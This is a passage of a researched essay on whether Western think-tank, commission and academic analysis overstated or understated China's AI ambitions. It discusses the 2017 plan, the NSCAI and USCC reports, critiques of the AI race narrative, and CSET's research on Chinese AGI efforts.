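# Did Western research on China's AI overstate or understate the threat?

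## Who studies China's AI, and what the two charges are

Since 2017, think tanks, university centres and official commissions in the West, most of them American, have studied China's artificial intelligence and advised governments on how to respond to it. Some critics say this work overstates the threat, while others say it understates it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made the first charge in The Wire China in September 2025. They wrote that American technologists and policymakers had spread a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, when "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI". Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, made the second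 charge in response to op-eds by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general. The op-eds had praised China for putting AI to practical use across its society. The CSET researchers replied that this praise was incomplete because China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI".

### The 2017 plan

Both sides draw on the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. Four China specialists had translated the whole text into English by 1 August, and their translation is now DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan's targets came in three stages. By 2020 China was to match the most advanced countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 some of its technologies were to lead the world, and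 the core industry was to pass 400 billion yuan. By 2030 China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth more than 10 trillion.

Much in the plan would have worried an American security official. The drafters called AI "a new focus of international competition", wanted it to strengthen national defence, and told civilian and military researchers to share their results. They also hoped it would help the state to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", for the sake of social stability. But they acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, lacked high-end chips, and had nowhere near enough top researchers. They asked for AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessments by 2025. The plan's three sets of targets do not mention AGI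 by name, although CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* reads the plan as an announcement that China meant to build it.

In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, the commentary published alongside their translation of the plan, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) disagreed about how to read it. Rogier Creemers, of the Leiden Asia Centre, did not think the plan was a moonshot. He compared it to a "Santa's list of desiderata", which said little about how to reach its goals beyond spending money and included some phrases only to soothe rival ministries. He thought it was a mistake to see the plan merely as a bid for world domination or to dismiss it as paperwork, since officials had spent real political capital on it and would put considerable resources behind it. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster expected private companies to lead more than planners would. Elsa Kania took the plan's ambition more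 at face value and thought China might come to lead the new AI revolution, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process".

Washington paid more attention to the plan's ambition than to the caveats. Ding recalled in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview, that many prominent people called the plan a "Sputnik moment", and many Western observers assumed that a country with such a plan must already be a leader. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

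The text set a target date of 2030 and gave a security rationale, and because it was in bureaucratic Chinese, it created work for people who could read it. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reissued the translation as *In Their Own Words*. Congress created a commission on AI and national security in 2018. When CSET opened the following year, its founding director, Jason Matheny, said in the Georgetown University announcement that on AI "the demand for policy analysis has grown much faster than the supply". He was speaking of AI policy in general, but much of what officials wanted to know was about China.

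### Who does the research

Two of the main producers of this research are official bodies. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) in 2018, and Schmidt chaired it. In 2021 its members warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", and asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on the sale of chipmaking equipment. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is older and permanent, and reports to Congress every year on how trade with China affects national security. In 2024 its members recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) treat this proposal as a landmark in American rhetoric about an AI race.

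CSET began with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. CSET's analysts read Chinese papers and policy documents in bulk. Matheny had run IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, and also sat on the NSCAI. He later moved to RAND, a research corporation that grew out of Air Force planning after the Second World War and still does much of its work for the US government. RAND has published work that treats AGI as a problem of rivalry between states. Paul Scharre studies the competition in AI at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and security think tank in Washington.

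The Carnegie Endowment and Brookings are general foreign-policy institutions with China specialists on staff. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describe Chinese AI policy since 2017 as cycling between control and growth, depending on how strong Beijing believes itself to be at the time. Kyle Chan works in Brookings' China centre, and in June 2026 the host of Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) asked him and a colleague whether racing is the right framework at all.

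ChinAI is a weekly newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates what Chinese scholars and bloggers write about AI. It is far smaller than the others, and its readers include policymakers; Ding has testified before the USCC. He also takes sides. In issue 360, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he mocked the AI company Anthropic for expecting AGI soon and called AGI "always two years away from being two years away".

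Some of these people went on to make the policy they had written about. In October 2022, the US introduced export controls that limit which chips and chipmaking tools may go to China. Transformer recounts that *WIRED* traced key work on these controls to several officials who had overlapped at CSET and in the White House science office.

### What would count as inflation, or understatement

Threat inflation means presenting a rival as more capable, more hostile or a more urgent danger than the available evidence supports. Threat understatement is the opposite error, presenting a rival as weaker or less ambitious than the evidence supports.

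Both charges depend on the evidence available when a claim was made. Ding said in 2023 that Chinese labs had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. The later success of the Chinese company DeepSeek does not by itself make that an understatement. Critics would have to show that the evidence in 2023 already pointed to a faster catch-up. Similarly, a commentator who announced in 2017 that China led the world in AI was overstating its position, whatever happened afterwards. A wrong claim does not prove that someone was careless with evidence, though a long run of errors in one direction would be a reason to suspect it.

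Neither error requires bad faith. Rendall and colleagues, who side with those who think the threat is inflated, think that some promoters of the race probably believe what they say while others may be exaggerating on purpose. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, recalls the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials made policy on estimates of Soviet strength that later proved false. It also quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz on the opposite danger, that a United States that takes its superiority for granted might be overtaken, as the Royal Navy was by the aircraft carrier in the middle of the twentieth century. Most of the critics in the review worry about exaggeration, and one, Jinghan Zeng, holds that existing analyses "vastly exaggerate" China's progress in AI and the threat it poses. But He and Heeks found their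 62 academic publications by searching for the phrase "AI cold war", which will turn up more people who want to argue about the phrase than people who have measured Chinese models.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has put the charge more strongly elsewhere. The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing to reach decisive AI first, so that slowing down means losing. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says this narrative "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He mostly blames companies and their allies, along with some commissions and think tanks. He does not accuse the whole field, and could hardly do so, since the *Transformer* article, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, relies on Matt Sheehan of Carnegie and Chan of Brookings to explain what Beijing wants. CSET's researchers likewise set out to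 correct op-ed writers, one of whom had chaired the NSCAI. The research community is therefore as much a source of both charges as a target of them.

Overstating the threat and understating it carry different risks. The introduction to *PLA Daily Translation* (2026), an English version of a Chinese military newspaper's article on AGI and war, says the United States risks needless escalation if it overestimates China's ambitions, and risks being caught off guard if it underestimates China's strategic awareness. Someone who fears war more than defeat will accept more risk of being caught off guard, and will tend to call an assessment exaggerated when a colleague considers it prudent.

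### Capability, aims and policy

Arguments about China's AI usually contain three claims, about how capable China is, what its leaders want, and what the United States should do. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these claims as one.

The two accusations that opened this section both concern China's aims. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke credit Chinese models of 2024 with matching the performance of the Western frontier, so they are not claiming that Chinese AI is weak. The CSET researchers say the state is paying for several routes to AGI at once, including brain-inspired systems and robots that learn from the physical world, but they don't say China is about to reach it. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a government can fund research towards AGI for decades without racing anyone to it.

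Chan (2026) also made a claim about aims when he told a congressional committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He has written in his newsletter that Beijing and Washington agree on how important AI is, and that he is puzzled by how far they diverge on AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, interviewed by Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, say the opposite after working on thousands of Chinese documents: "Both sides are talking the same endgame." To settle this disagreement, researchers need speeches, budgets and plans rather than benchmark scores, and some judgement about which of these sources Chinese officials take seriously.

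Claims about capability need other evidence, and the answer may depend on what is measured. Carnegie's analysts note that American companies have far more capital and compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI) than their Chinese peers. The CSET researchers say China is ahead in diffusion, which means spreading a technology through an economy rather than inventing its most advanced form. These claims can both be true in 2026. In 2023, Ding rated China's capacity for diffusion as middling, so either Ding and the CSET researchers disagree or China's capacity has changed since then.

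It is easy to miss when an argument moves from China's aims to its capability or to policy. Observers who took a target for 2030 as proof of leadership in 2017 inferred capability from aims. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke move from aims to policy when they conclude that the United States should act on China's interest in cooperation. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that Beijing would keep an agreement. Rendall and colleagues rely less on China's intentions. They think China is not yet committed to racing, but their main argument is that a race could end in war or in loss of control over the AI, which would be a reason to avoid one even if China were racing hard.

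People's views of China's progress in AI do not determine their views on policy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants tighter chip controls and warns that China could surpass the United States if it builds powerful AI first, which implies that it has not done so yet. Helen Toner also judged China to be behind, but she argued that fears that regulation would give China the lead were overblown, because Chinese language models relied heavily on American research. She made this argument in the *Foreign Affairs* article summarised in CSET's *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. Toner has been at CSET since its founding and became its interim executive director in 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*. In 2023, *Regulate or Compete?*, from the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, combined the two positions. It judged China to be behind, expected chip controls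 to help keep it there, and supported guardrails at home even if they slowed innovation somewhat.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rates China far higher and wants neither. In November 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, then said later the same day that it was "nanoseconds behind America", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). In the *Financial Times* interview he also complained that American states might produce "50 new regulations". Six months earlier he had called export controls a failure, as Dyos (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*; they had just cost his company a write-down of $5.5 billion. Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips to China, which is a good reason to check his estimate but doesn't show whether it is right.

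### Hawks and engagement-minded analysts

The same caution applies to the two labels people in this field give each other, which describe what a person wants governments to do. A hawk sees China mainly as an adversary and favours restriction, military preparation or faster American development. An engagement-minded analyst thinks dialogue and selective cooperation with China are possible and useful, whatever their view of its strength.

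Kuntz (2024), in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*, traces the rise of China hawks in Congress to Chinese espionage, including the theft of US government personnel records, and then to the oppression of the Uyghurs and the pandemic. House Republicans formed a China Task Force in 2020, and a select committee followed in 2023. Kuntz, a critic of the hawks, finds that politicians rarely spell out what they fear from a China equipped with AI, and that hawks are primed to see Chinese capabilities in the most threatening light.

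Writers who favor engagement with China can be quite critical of Beijing. A contributor to War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, concedes that China's role in international AI governance may have been "more performative than substantive", but still wants the United States to take part because otherwise China will get the diplomatic credit. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written by someone who spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China, calls the competition and the risks real but rejects a strategy of maximum acceleration and maximum denial of chips.

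A preference can bias how a person reads evidence, so it is fair to check the evidence more closely when a finding suits its author. In 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a pro-business think tank with industry funding, reported that Chinese firms did more than copy and had become good at innovating in several fields, including AI. Kuntz reasonably predicted that hawks in Congress would use the report to argue for cutting China off from more technology. Within months, DeepSeek had released a model that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who are not hawks, consider level with the Western frontier.

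## The case that the threat was inflated

The argument that Western experts inflated the threat has four steps. First, there is little evidence that China is racing to build AGI. Second, official commissions, companies and some researchers said that it was. Third, they stood to gain from saying so. Fourth, repeating the claim could make it true, because a government that keeps hearing that its rival is racing may decide to race too. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others, and a reader can accept one without accepting the rest.

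### From a warning to an accusation

The argument is almost as old as China's 2017 plan. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written four months after the plan came out, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) worried that either a real race to develop AI or mere talk of one could push developers to cut corners on safety, or make conflict more likely. They thought the talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had just announced its bid for global leadership. But they wanted to find other ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration. This view was respectable in the industry at the time. The paper shared a conference's best-paper award, sponsored by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies had set up.

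In *China in Global Tech Discourse* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, Shazeda Ahmed and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute in New York described the "arms race" as a way for large technology companies to justify their expansion and fend off calls for restraint. Two years later, researchers at the institute thought the idea of a race had grown from an occasional talking point into an institution, with its own organisations and draft laws. They found companies and security officials using it to resist antitrust action and privacy law, and to win public money for large AI projects. A press photograph of Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing showed that he planned to answer any proposal to break up Facebook by saying it would strengthen Chinese companies.

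Some of these arguments misdescribed China. Lobbyists portrayed it as a place where companies could do as they liked with people's data, when Beijing was writing data-protection laws and taking antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent. But most of the institute's case is about how people used the race, and lobbyists can use a true claim for their own ends. Not every official accepted the lobbyists' arguments, either. In its 2021 order on competition, the Biden administration rejected the idea that America needed its own monopolies to compete with foreign ones.

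Ó hÉigeartaigh's position hardened over these years. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. He argues that the actual race is between companies, most of them American. Extracts in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* show that he takes the technology seriously. He writes that the story assumes, among other things, that AI will speed up AI research and that a leader could eventually hold its advantage permanently, and he accepts that such a point may come. He worries that some officials already believe this while others think they are in an ordinary technology contest. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held very different ideas of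 what the bomb could do.

### How thin the evidence is

A state racing to build AGI would have to spend heavily, concentrate its best chips in a few places and eventually work in secret. Critics have looked for these signs and mostly not found them. According to Transformer, Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt to reach AGI by the American method would require. The sums are also small. Zhipu, a Chinese company whose chief executive talks of building AGI, had raised about $2 billion by May 2026, including its stock-market flotation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers thought current methods were a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing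 like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

A few signs point the other way, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists several from 2025. The Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI and robotics. Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective. Chinese authorities reportedly warned leading AI figures not to travel to the United States, for fear that they would reveal confidential information or be used as bargaining chips. The travel warning looks like the start of the secrecy that critics say is missing, but a government might also issue one to protect ordinary trade secrets.

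Nearly all of this evidence is public, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China isn't behaving as if it were racing, "at any rate in public". So critics can fairly say nobody has shown that China is sprinting. Their stronger claim, that it isn't, depends on assuming that a sprint would be visible by now.

Some hawks have conceded the weaker claim. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), one of the most widely read American essays in favour of racing. He treated China's effort as a future possibility, writing that the picture could change "if and when the CCP mobilizes".

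In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer recounts, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had already launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024, a government commission also made the comparison to the Manhattan Project.

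### The National Security Commission on AI

The NSCAI came first, though, and its final report of March 2021 features prominently in both AI Now's account and Transformer's. The commissioners called China a peer of the United States in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, and warned that it could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change. Besides the extra military spending and the controls on chipmaking equipment, they asked for more federal money for AI research and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers.

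Many of the people who asked for this stood to gain from it. Schmidt's panel of fifteen included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business; and senior figures from Microsoft and Google Cloud. All these companies sell computing to the government. The vice-chair, Robert Work, had been deputy secretary of defence.

The report, though, is a weaker example of threat inflation than its critics suggest. None of these recommendations depends on China racing to build AGI. The forecast was conditional and had a deadline, so anyone can check it. The commissioners also sometimes argued against the interests of the companies represented on the commission. They called the concentration of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness, because a few firms were drawing talent away from start-ups and government, and the cost of computing was leaving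 start-ups with "narrowing paths to growth".

AI Now's researchers acknowledge this, but they point to how the commission's findings on concentration were later used. Officials cited them in support of a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of data and computing for researchers. The officials' plan relied on partnerships with private firms, and the institute told them that the government would probably end up renting the computing from the same large companies whose power the commission had complained about.

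The commission closed in October 2021. That same month Schmidt, who had money in AI himself, and the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, started the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), modelled on a 1956 Rockefeller project about how to wage the Cold War. SCSP had the same leaders and goals as the commission, but it was permanent, and Congress had not asked for its advice. By 2022 its staff were recommending "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI.

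### The call for a Manhattan Project

The charge of inflation applies much better to the USCC's annual report of November 2024. Its first recommendation was a Manhattan Project-like programme to develop AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, went through the report the same day, looking for the commissioners' evidence that China was racing to build AGI. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he wrote that its 793 pages and 344 endnotes mentioned AGI only a handful of times, all in the passages recommending that America race to build it. He found little about China's intentions beyond summaries of its wish to build an AI industry that could withstand American restrictions. Lovely did not claim that China wasn't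 racing, but he asked why the commissioners had left out solid evidence if they had it. Helberg did not reply to him. Reuters had printed Helberg's claim unchallenged in a 300-word story, and Lovely pointed out that far more people would read that story than the report.

Lovely also listed the commissioners' mistakes. They referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. They compared the performance of ChatGPT, an interface, with that of the models it runs on. They called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model", and wrote that generative AI can "transmit algorithms" into text and images, which Lovely took to be a garbled version of a definition by the consultancy McKinsey. In their leading recommendation, they defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people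 would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so Congress could not have known when the programme had succeeded.

Some readers who shared Lovely's alarm thought that pointing out the commission's errors was beside the point. They argued that someone can get product names wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously, and that mocking the commissioners' expertise would only start a fight. One of these readers complained that Lovely offered little evidence of his own, and that a 2017 Chinese plan didn't show what Chinese leaders privately thought in 2024, since almost everyone had changed their mind about AI in between. Lovely replied that the mistakes were basic, that a commission asking for an arms race should have had someone who knew the product names read the draft, and that its failure to find evidence was itself fairly convincing evidence.

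The readers are right that the mistakes have no bearing on China's intentions, but they do affect how far to trust the commissioners' comparisons of American and Chinese models, which are claims about capability. Lovely's last point is good, but he slightly overstates it. The commissioners had every reason to print proof of a Chinese sprint if they had it, so its absence is some evidence against one. But a public report can't contain classified intelligence, and a commission that never looked very hard would also have found no proof.

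In his reply, Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, passed on an account by Steve Hsu, who had just returned from meetings with investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu said there was no race. According to him, nobody in China wanted to spend a billion dollars on one training run without explicit backing from the country's top leaders, and people were quietly confident that they could copy any American breakthrough within a few years and then make more money from it. This is second-hand testimony from one traveller, but it is more credible because Hsu has talked up Chinese science for years and the account went against what he had long been predicting.

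Gwern then asked what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. China would see that it could be done and start a crash programme. In the meantime, the United States could try to sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten air strikes, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy the economic growth until its lead ran out. Gwern thought that people who favoured racing had no answer, and he compared them to the leaders of the original Manhattan Project, who carried on after it was obvious that Germany had no serious bomb programme. This objection would hold even if Helberg had been right about China.

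The proposal had little immediate effect. Katzke and Futerman wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* (January 2025) that this way of thinking was gaining influence but had not yet significantly changed military or industrial policy, and that most American politicians still had the more modest aim of a general technological advantage over China. Official language has since moved towards the commission's. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. But the administration later let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take such loosening as a sign that the American government hasn't consistently been racing either.

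### Who gains from exaggeration

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain why people would claim there was a race when they couldn't show it by drawing on the political scientist Jack Snyder, who studied how great powers talked themselves into needless expansion. In Snyder's account, a small group stands to gain from a competitive policy, such as a naval build-up. The group gets most of the benefit while the whole country shares the cost, so it has a reason to exaggerate the foreign danger. It also knows more about the subject than politicians and voters do, so they can't easily tell when it is exaggerating. Lovely draws a parallel with the "missile gap", which defence officials and hawkish politicians promoted until new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

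AI companies have the interest this mechanism requires. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, and that his company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Companies also use the race to argue against regulation. They have privileged information too, but it is about their own technology. OpenAI's staff know what their next model can do, but they have no special knowledge of the Politburo. When Altman described a Chinese AGI project to intelligence officials, it was their job to know about such things, and at least one of them eventually saw through him. The companies have a greater advantage with officials who know little about AI, because claims about China tend to accompany claims about how near AGI is.

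Researchers who specialise in China, by contrast, do know more about the country than the people they advise. Alarm benefits them, since a frightening rival brings grants, jobs and invitations to testify, but they gain less than a company with a contract at stake. The record also doesn't show them all exaggerating the threat, as Snyder's mechanism predicts they would. In April 2019 CNAS, a defence think tank that might have expected to benefit from an arms race, promoted a *Foreign Affairs* article that called the arms-race narrative a mistake (CNAS 2019). The article argued that the perception of a race would prompt every country to rush out unsafe systems, and that this was a greater danger than falling behind. The specialists also publish their translations, so other people can check them, whereas the groups in Snyder's mechanism kept their information to themselves.

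The mechanism fits commissions best, because they can combine an industry's interests with the authority of a public body. A journalist would treat a claim about China from Amazon or Palantir as lobbying, but the same claim sounds like a finding when it comes from a commissioner or appears in a report to Congress.

However, researchers can exaggerate the threat without having an interest in doing so. He and Heeks attribute much of the exaggeration to what scholars of international relations call securitisation, in which officials and commentators come to treat a technology with civilian uses as a matter of national security. Researchers can pick up that view from colleagues. Interests can also lead people to understate the threat. Analysts who have built careers on dialogue with Chinese counterparts have a reason to interpret Beijing's actions charitably, and critics who want a treaty on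 AI have a reason to conclude that China is a willing partner.

### Older fears of China

Kerry McInerney has a different explanation for why thin evidence was persuasive. In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), a peer-reviewed article, she argues that earlier critics of the arms-race story paid too little attention to the role of race. She thinks the story depends on the myth of a "clash of civilizations", which treats China and the United States as opposed cultures and makes cooperation look naive before anyone has tried it. She also finds two older ideas about Asia in the story. The "Yellow Peril" is the fear, common in Europe and America from the nineteenth century, that Asian peoples would overrun the West. Techno-Orientalism imagines Asians as technically brilliant but less than human.

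After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Palantir's chief technology officer told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, describes commentators who cast the contest as a battle over the future of human progress that the Chinese must lose. Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak had already objected to American plans for "clean networks" free of Chinese technology, because they thought the phrase echoed an old association of Chinese people with dirt.

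McInerney gives a reason to distrust an audience's readiness to believe, including that of her own readers, but none of this shows that any particular estimate of Chinese AI was too high. A person can describe a strong rival in ugly language and still be right about its strength. Stereotypes can also push estimates down. The belief that Chinese engineers only copy is as old a prejudice as the belief that they are about to take over, and analysts who held the first would have underestimated China.

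### Whether the talk could make itself true

Rendall and colleagues think that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the race narrative becomes widely accepted. The reasoning is familiar from other arms races. Chinese leaders read that Washington sees AGI as a weapon that will decide who runs the world, and that Washington intends to build it first. Whatever they thought of AGI before, they now have to consider what an American monopoly would mean for them. Washington then sees each step they take in response, such as guarding their researchers or stockpiling chips, as proof that it was right.

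Direct evidence that this is happening is scarce. The best example in Transformer's article comes from Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America. Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the US released its AI Action Plan, which opened by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting remarked that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is a plausible account of how talk of a race might do harm inside the Chinese system, but it is one remark and doesn't show that any Chinese policy changed.

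This prediction is also in some tension with the rest of the critics' case. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about race talk in 2017. Nine years later, after much more of it and after American chip controls that must have alarmed Beijing more than any essay did, Rendall and colleagues still don't think China is committed to racing. If they are right, the prediction has been slow to come true. Critics could answer that officials only began to take AGI seriously after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the real provocation is recent. If so, the prediction is still largely untested.

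Talk of an AI race with China could do damage even if China does nothing. If American companies believe, or persuade regulators, that a pause would hand victory to China, they will cut corners in a race against each other. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's original warning covered this case.

### The hawks' reply

Hawks have a good answer to much of this. Governments conceal their intentions and can change them much faster than a rival can build data centres or train engineers, so it is prudent to prepare for what China could do, whatever intentions its documents describe. The critics' own evidence strengthens this argument. If Chinese companies could match the Western frontier in 2024 without a national crash programme, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke believe they did, then China could start late and still finish close to the West. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of a few months might be decisive once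 AI began to speed up AI research, and that only a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it for safety.

One can also believe in the race without wanting to speed it up. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two "barely controlled AI races", one between companies and one between superpowers, and regrets how little sign there is of an arms control agreement. He, like the Asia Society's Alvin Graylin, would find Ó hÉigeartaigh's word "fiction" too strong.

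Rendall and colleagues reply that racing is not obviously the cautious choice. Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, that the United States could then frighten China into accepting its terms or disarm it with tolerable losses, and that the American government would use its lead to work on safety. If any of these assumptions fails, racing could itself lead to war or the loss of control over AI, and a cautious government has to consider those dangers as well as the danger of coming second.

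Many advocates of racing claim more than prudence requires. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that they commonly say China would race whatever the United States did, so diplomacy would be useless. If this were true, there would be no need to worry about provoking China. But the claim assumes confidence about Chinese intentions, while the advocates' best argument is that those intentions are hidden.

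Helberg could have told Reuters that nobody outside Beijing knew whether China was racing, and that the United States shouldn't wait to find out. That would have been a defensible argument for securing American laboratories against theft, for hiring more people to read what Chinese officials and scientists write, and for watching where China's chips and new data centres go, since large data centres are hard to hide. It would have been a weaker argument for a Manhattan Project, because the scientists on the original one justified their work by their belief that Germany was already building a bomb.

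## The case that China's ambitions were understated

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two researchers at CSET, were collecting documents on China's pursuit of AGI while American commissioners were announcing a Chinese race to AGI without documents to support the claim. Hannas had been the CIA's senior expert on published Chinese sources, and Chang is CSET's senior specialist in Chinese science and technology. They think Western developers and policymakers give nearly all their attention to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and so miss other routes to AGI that the Chinese state is paying for.

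If the Chinese government is backing several cheaper approaches to AI at once, some of the evidence that China is not racing becomes weaker. Pooled chips and enormous training runs are signs of the American approach, and China might pursue the others without either.

### More than one route to AGI

Hannas and Chang were making this argument before ChatGPT came out. Their 2021 paper, *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, warned that China had a state-backed plan to make breakthroughs by modelling human cognition, and that the United States was bad at tracking foreign technology. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) described about 30 Chinese organisations working on conventional machine learning, brain-inspired AI (which copies the structure or workings of the brain) or brain-computer interfaces (which connect a brain directly to a machine). The report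 did not treat human-level AI as especially probable, and it acknowledged that methods needing a lot of data and computing got most of the resources in China, as they did elsewhere.

CSET researchers then went through Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022 to check whether the research supported China's stated aim. They found that most papers were about routine applications, but that enough dealt with possible precursors of AGI to make the aim credible. Hannas told Kuo (2024), in *China's National Power and Artificial Intelligence*, that China had 31 facilities dedicated to brain-inspired AI. His team surveyed Chinese AI scientists, and 84 per cent of those who answered thought this approach had the better chance of success. He contrasted China's hedging with a Western "monoculture". In January 2025, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected statements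 from senior Chinese scientists who thought it unwise to rely on LLMs alone. The paper added that China also had pragmatic reasons to pursue several approaches. One obvious reason is that China can't buy enough advanced chips.

In their own interview with Kuo, for the magazine The Diplomat, Hannas and Chang set out to correct several "myths" about Chinese AGI, starting with what the term means. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, literally means "general artificial intelligence", but sceptics point out that it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. A Chinese official who calls for it may therefore not be calling for a machine as clever as a person. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?*, an imagined debate, reads the top leadership's first use of the term this way. Hannas and Chang reply that Pei Wang, a colleague of the AGI researcher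 Ben Goertzel, proposed the Chinese term for the same concept as AGI, and that Chinese authors often put "AGI" in brackets after it.

In 2022, Hannas and colleagues had argued nearly the opposite. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, they took the term to mean a search for more broadly capable AI, whether less capable than people, equally capable or more capable. They praised the term for having "no necessary connection" with the ideas that Westerners attach to AGI. A CSET translator later cited their report when choosing "general purpose AI" as the English version. Usage may have changed since ChatGPT, and an author who writes "AGI" in brackets presumably means AGI. But the term alone is weak evidence either way, so a reader has to look at the kind of AI each document calls for.

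Elsewhere in their work, the pair dispute the common belief that China must choose between using AI widely and pursuing AGI. Many of the Chinese scientists they quote think a machine would acquire general intelligence through wide use. The pair also dispute the common view that China only copies. Hannas told Kuo that China supports its AI through every channel for acquiring foreign technology that his team had previously identified, but that nobody should disparage China's own research.

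### The Wuhan project

Hannas and Chang think foreigners have overlooked Wuhan in particular. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, May 2025) draws on local newspapers, government notices, research institutes' websites and a national funding guide to describe two projects in the same development zone. In May 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and the zone's managers announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" that would bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. In November 2022, a group led by Peking University opened an institute to build a "large-scale social simulator". Its chief scientist is Zhu Songchun, a former UCLA professor who founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI).

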